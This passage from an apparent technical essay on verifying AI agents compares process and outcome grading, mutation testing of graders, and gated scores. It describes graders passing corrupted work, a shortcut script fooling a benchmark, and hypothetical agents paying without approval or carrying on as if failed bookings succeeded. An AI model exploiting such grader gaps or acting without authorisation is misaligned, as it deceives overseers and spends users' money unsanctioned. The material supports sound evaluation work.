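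The Universal Verifier's results also vary between repetitions with identical prompts, with kappa on outcome verdicts ranging from 0.64 to 0.71. A gain of 0.05 after a prompt change may therefore be due to chance. To reduce this variation, the verifier can repeat its final scoring steps, then take the median process score and the majority outcome verdict. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority of three verdicts is wrong about 10% of the time.

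Voting doesn't help when every attempt lacks the same information. Scale AI's judge scored a reference answer known to be correct at only 0.5 because the software that prepared the document had left out its charts. The judge still marked the chart items as correct while noting that it couldn't verify them, much like the judges that gave credit for answers without data. When another model described the charts, the score rose to 0.98, and the judge could also catch a chart that showed a loss as a gain.

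### Planting errors to test the verifier

Human labels can show how often a verifier is wrong on ordinary runs, but those runs may not contain the error a developer is most worried about. The developer can instead plant that error in correct work. The database study tested its own check in a similar way, by deliberately damaging databases. Software engineers call this *mutation testing* when they use it to check their tests.

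In September 2026, Shi and colleagues reported such a test on Scale AI's checking programs. Coding models had written 603 of them, and all had given full marks to the correct reference answers. The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished documents for 38 tasks. None of the 38 programs failed its corrupted document. Twenty-five still gave full marks. The other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because they averaged the error with many correct items.

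Scale AI has a commercial interest in showing that verifiers need careful testing, and the 38 tasks came from its own office-work dataset, so the result may not apply to other companies' verifiers. But the result shows that giving full marks to a correct answer is weak evidence that a verifier works, since a program that passes everything would do the same.

Agreement between verifiers isn't enough either, as the same company's comparison of its checkers with its judge shows. They agreed on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed. This figure leaves out the items the judge failed, and verifiers that overlook the same error still count as agreeing.

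For long runs, a developer should vary where the planted error occurs as well as its type. In the meeting run, the same unauthorised payment could come at step 20, 150 or 290. A verifier that catches it only at step 290 relies too heavily on the end of the run. The developer should also plant harmless changes, such as comparing the halls in a different order, because a verifier that rejects every altered run would also catch every planted error.

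## When checking the result is enough, and how to combine checks into a score

Every check on an agent's run takes work to build and operate, and every check is sometimes wrong. Grading only the result avoids much of that work, and for some tasks it is the better choice.

### The case for grading only the result

After choosing a hall, the agent in the meeting run might still have to order the catering, send the invitation, fill in the budget sheet, reserve hotel rooms and hire a bus. If these five jobs don't depend on one another, the agent can do them in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and it can do each job in several ways, so nobody can list every acceptable route in advance. Anthropic found that tests requiring a set sequence of tool calls were too brittle, because agents regularly found valid approaches the designers hadn't anticipated, and it usually prefers to grade what the agent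 produced. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against rigid tool sequences for complex tasks.

Constraints on order largely avoid this problem, but other objections apply to process grading more generally.

Checking only the result requires fewer labels than checking every step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant that reasons through 12 legal steps. Labelling the process takes 12 judgements, while labelling the outcome takes one. False alarms also accumulate when a judge labels every step of a long run, whereas a single check of the result can raise only one.

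Graders that check results also make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. According to Anthropic, the grader rejected "96.12" because the key was "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After fixes to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Opus 4.5 also failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the expected one. The airline might have objected to this, but a developer would have to read the run to notice the issue.

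### What the mathematics experiments found

The comparison between process and outcome labels began with school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one version of a language model on its own solutions, selected only for correct final answers, and another to imitate complete solutions written by people. The first version needed a label of one to four tokens per problem, while the second needed hundreds of tokens.

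The model trained with outcome labels and the model trained on full solutions gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. Their reasoning differed more: when the final answer was correct, raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. In one such solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". The raters often disagreed about what counted as a fault, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

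Uesato and colleagues also trained *reward models*, which score solutions so that a program can pick the best one. A reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human labels of steps 85% of the time, but with its training labels only 77% of the time, probably because recognising a correct step was easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that mathematics may be a special case, because a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer there. In other tasks, bad conduct can improve the result. For example, an agent that pays for a hall without waiting for approval may secure it before another customer does.

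In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for process labels. They used harder problems, a stronger model and about 800,000 human step labels, compared with fewer than 10,000 in the earlier study. A fixed model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. When the reward model was trained on step labels, the system solved 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

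The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Step labels still gave better results than outcome labels, partly because outcome labels accepted solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Labels from a large reward model that judged whole solutions, and could reject those with faulty reasoning, were better for training than labels based only on the final answer.

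Step labels can now be produced automatically. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes how Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method, replaces human labels by generating several continuations from a step and counting how many reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* itself takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

Agents' actions are harder to label. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so developers have to estimate it from the outcome. These labels miss the same errors as the outcome grader. If the agent pays the deposit too early and most continuations still end with a booked hall, the early payment gets a good label.

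### A theorem in favour of outcome labels

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that one can in principle learn almost as much from outcome labels as from step labels. In their model, each step earns a reward that depends on the state and the action, but the learner sees only the total for the run. The learner then fits step rewards whose sums match the observed totals. For example, if runs with a certain mistake score 0.2 less than otherwise identical runs, the fit attributes the 0.2 difference to that mistake.

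The learner then uses the fitted rewards to predict the average total of a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing actions. Leaving out a constant, the error is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|M|/δ) / N)

where H is the number of steps, N is the number of runs in the data, |M| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the data cover what the new policy does. The error grows only polynomially with the length of the run. Even so, to keep this guarantee for runs ten times as long, the learner needs 1,000 times as many of them if everything else stays the same.

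The theorem assumes that the runs are independent and come from one policy, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. C must also be reasonably small, where C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the old policy did. Suppose the old policy chose between two options at random at each of 20 steps, and the new one always picks the first. C is 2 if the state includes none of the earlier choices, but 2^20, or more than a million, if it includes all of them. A language model's context often contains the whole history, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes a ratio for entire runs. The guarantee may therefore be of little practical use for a long agent task.

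A more basic limit is that R must be the sum of all the step rewards, so a payment without approval has to lower R. A grader that compares only final states gives the same R whether approval came before or after the payment. The theorem shows that a learner can work out which steps lowered R, but this doesn't help when a fault leaves R unchanged.

For agents that gather their own data during training, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that outcome feedback is enough under similar conditions, but can require far more runs than feedback on each step. In a two-step problem they construct, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward function under outcome feedback, but only polynomially with feedback on each step.

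### When the result carries its own justification

A computer-checked proof is the clearest case where the result is enough. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of the theorem in Lean in August 2026. The theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code, and the final proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems.

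In the run's early attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof came from those attempts. This doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, because Lean checks every logical step in the finished text, regardless of which agent wrote it or how many attempts failed first.

A verifier must still check that the formal statement is the intended theorem. If it covered only exponents up to 100, Lean would accept a correct proof of a much weaker result. In this case, a comparison program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. The verifier must also check what the proof assumes, since an agent could add the theorem itself as an axiom or leave a placeholder where a proof should be. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*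 reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders.

Lean checks the proof but not what the agents did to produce it. If an agent had deleted another team's files to free up disk space, the proof would still pass. Checking the result is enough only if the result can be verified without knowing how it was produced, the check covers everything the user cares about, and the agent can't do harm while it works. A developer can often meet the last condition by running the agent in a sealed environment with a spending limit.

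Most results are less complete evidence of their own correctness. Unit tests show only that a program works on the tested inputs. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a program that earned the benchmark's reward although it violated the acceptance condition stated in the task. The paper's verifier found an input that demonstrated the fault, which a developer could rerun to confirm the verdict.

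A verifier can sometimes block a shortcut by checking more of the result. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh (2026) rebuilds a task in which agents fit curves to the peaks in graphene measurements and report a ratio that indicates defects. A short script that only read the peak heights got the right ratio on all eight test problems, so Ghosh adds a check of the fitted values for each peak. This is still outcome grading, but the script no longer passes.

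The meeting run only partly meets these conditions. A program can confirm from the final budget sheet that the amounts add up to $28,400. But the booking doesn't show whether the hall has step-free access, or whether finance approved the deposit before the agent paid it. The agent also sends messages and spends money as it works, so the steps themselves can cause harm.

### Averages and gates

A developer who has several checks has to combine them into a score. Suppose a rubric for the meeting run has 20 equally weighted criteria, one of which is that wheelchair users can reach the hall. The other 19 cover things like the price, the menu and the layout of the invitation. An average is the number of criteria the agent met divided by 20. A gate multiplies that average by 1 if the hall is accessible and by 0 if it isn't.

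| Run | Accessible hall | Other criteria met | Average | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 19 of 19 | 95% | 0% |
| B | Yes | 15 of 19 | 80% | 80% |
| C | No | 0 of 19 | 0% | 0% |

Averaging puts run A first, although two of the guests can't get into the meeting. Gating puts run B first, as the user would want, but gives run A the same zero as run C, so it helps to report the average alongside the gated score.

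Giving the accessibility criterion more weight works less well than making it a gate. To guarantee that every run with an inaccessible hall scores below every run with an accessible one, the criterion has to outweigh the other 19 combined. With a weight of 20, run A would get 19/39, or 49%, while an agent that booked an accessible hall and did nothing else would get 51%.

Weights work better for faults that other good work can make up for. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) studies tasks that take a banker five hours on average, using rubrics in which experts weight each criterion separately. A report graded this way might reasonably lose a few points for a badly labelled chart. Anthropic also recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better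 than one that fails immediately.

### Which faults deserve a gate

A gate suits a fault that would make the whole result unacceptable, such as an inaccessible hall, a payment without approval, a leak of private data or a false statement that the user will rely on. The rule should also be clear enough that two experts would agree on whether the agent broke it. Minor faults, such as an unanswered question about parking, should only lower the score, although Procedure-Aware Evaluation's gate would reduce it to zero.

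The check behind a gate also has to be accurate, especially if the fault is rare. Suppose 1% of runs leak private data, and a judge catches 90% of the leaks but also flags 5% of clean runs. In 1,000 runs, it will flag 9 of the 10 leaks and about 50 of the 990 clean runs, so about 85% of the zeros will be wrong. With a judge like this, the developer should have a person confirm each flagged leak before applying the gate. A program that compares each message's recipients with a permitted list may be accurate enough to apply the gate without that review.

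### Keeping process and outcome scores separate

A single number can't show whether an agent succeeded through care or luck. *AGIBenchmark* tests for the difference by giving agents an ambiguous reply after an operation such as a booking. Each task has two versions, one in which the operation has taken effect and one in which it hasn't. A careful agent would look up the booking or, if a second booking could do no harm, try again.

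The 15 models completed 67 of 180 runs when the operation had taken effect, but only 14 of 180 when it hadn't. With a clear reply, they completed 70 of 180. In 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked the relevant state nor successfully retried. Many agents apparently carried on as if the operation had worked, which did no harm when it had but made the run fail when it hadn't. Scoring only the outcomes of runs where the operation had taken effect would have missed this problem.

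A good process score can't replace the outcome check either. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers two worlds in which all reports and audit replies are the same but success and failure are swapped. A learner that never verifies an outcome can't tell which world it is in, so no amount of auditing can guarantee that it learns the right behaviour unless the reports or audits themselves reveal the outcome. In the meeting run, the agent could follow every rule and send all the right messages even if the venue failed to enter the reservation.

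### Comparing models, deploying them and training them

A developer comparing models needs scores that separate them, and partial credit can do this when every model fails a strict test. The developer also needs to know why each model failed. In Ghosh's graphene task, 11 of the 13 failures by gpt-oss-120b had no results file, and the other two had a wrong fit. Both kinds of failure received the same score, but a developer would address them differently.

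A company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs to know how often it does something unacceptable. Gates and pass^k show this better than an average over many criteria. The company also needs enough test runs. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment in 1% of runs has about a 61% chance of completing 50 runs without one, so a clean record over 50 runs is weak evidence. Over 300 runs, the chance falls to about 5%. Once the agent is deployed, Anthropic recommends keeping a set of tasks that the agent should pass almost every time, so that a falling score reveals new faults.

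Graders must meet the highest standard in training, because the agent learns whatever earns a reward. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) therefore tests each grader with scripted cheats that must score zero. It also checks that repeated runs agree, tests what the agent can access, and compares real runs with their records. If a grader checked only the outcome and ignored early payments, training would reinforce those payments whenever they helped the agent secure a hall.

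Partial credit can also cause problems in training. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a task in which the agent had to issue a permit. An agent that did nothing earned a reward of 0.2, because a document that counted towards the score was already there at the start. Many training methods run a task several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. If eight attempts all earn 0.2, none is above average, and the agent learns nothing from them.

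Strict gates can cause the same problem. If an agent passes a gated task 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will score zero 66% of the time. Partial credit for real progress gives the agent something to learn from, as long as the grader measures progress from the initial state and a serious violation still cancels the reward.

Another *EnvOpt* task uses both kinds of grading. The agent had to archive certain files before deleting them, and the first verifier failed to detect an extra archive that the task prohibited. The revised verifier compares the complete final file system with the expected one and also checks that the agent performed only authorised archive and delete operations.

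### Spending a limited budget

People can't read every run. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. If reading a run takes 20 minutes, one person would need more than 7,000 hours to read them all. A developer has to decide which checks to apply to every run and which to reserve for a few.

One way to decide is to estimate the loss that each check would prevent:

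expected loss prevented = chance of the fault × loss if nobody catches it × share of faults the check catches

The table applies this to the meeting run with invented figures. The last two rows cover faults that the cheaper checks would miss.

| Check | Chance of fault | Loss | Share caught | Loss prevented per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program confirms approval before each large payment | 2% | $9,000 | 95% | $171 | $0.01 |
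| A judge looks for evidence that the hall is accessible | 5% | $4,000 | 80% | $160 | $0.50 |
| A judge checks everything that depended on Venue A | 10% | $1,500 | 70% | $105 | $1 |
| A person reads the whole run | 2% | $1,500 | 60% | $18 | $40 |
| The developer restarts the run 20 times with changed evidence | 1% | $2,000 | 50% | $10 | $30 |

With these figures, only the first three checks are worth applying to every run. A full estimate would also subtract the cost of false alarms. The approval check prevents a loss only if it happens before the payment goes through.

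A sensible plan is to have programs check the final state, unexpected changes and the order of important actions in every run. Judges can then examine the points where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. In the meeting run, these are the payments, the messages to guests, and the steps after the venue corrected its capacity or the harness shortened the agent's context. This costs much less than judging all 300 steps. A low-risk task in a sealed environment, such as reformatting a spreadsheet, may need only a check of the result.

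People should read the runs where a check has flagged a serious fault or where two checks disagree. Each review takes less work when they have evidence they can test quickly, such as the failing input that *Agent-as-a-Verifier* supplies. Choosing cases carefully also makes labels more useful. Lightman and colleagues estimated that when they concentrated on wrong solutions that their reward model had scored highly, each label was as useful as about 2.6 ordinary ones.

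Reviewers should spend some of their time reading randomly chosen runs that passed every check, because flagged runs can't show what the checks miss. If 10% of passing runs contain a hidden fault, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Reading a run takes more work than it saves on that run, but a fault found this way can become a quick check on every later run. The benefit to later runs also justifies restarting runs with changed evidence when the developer is choosing a model that will handle thousands of meetings.

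Extra checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. A query to the venue's booking system can therefore help much more than a second judge that reads the same record as the first.
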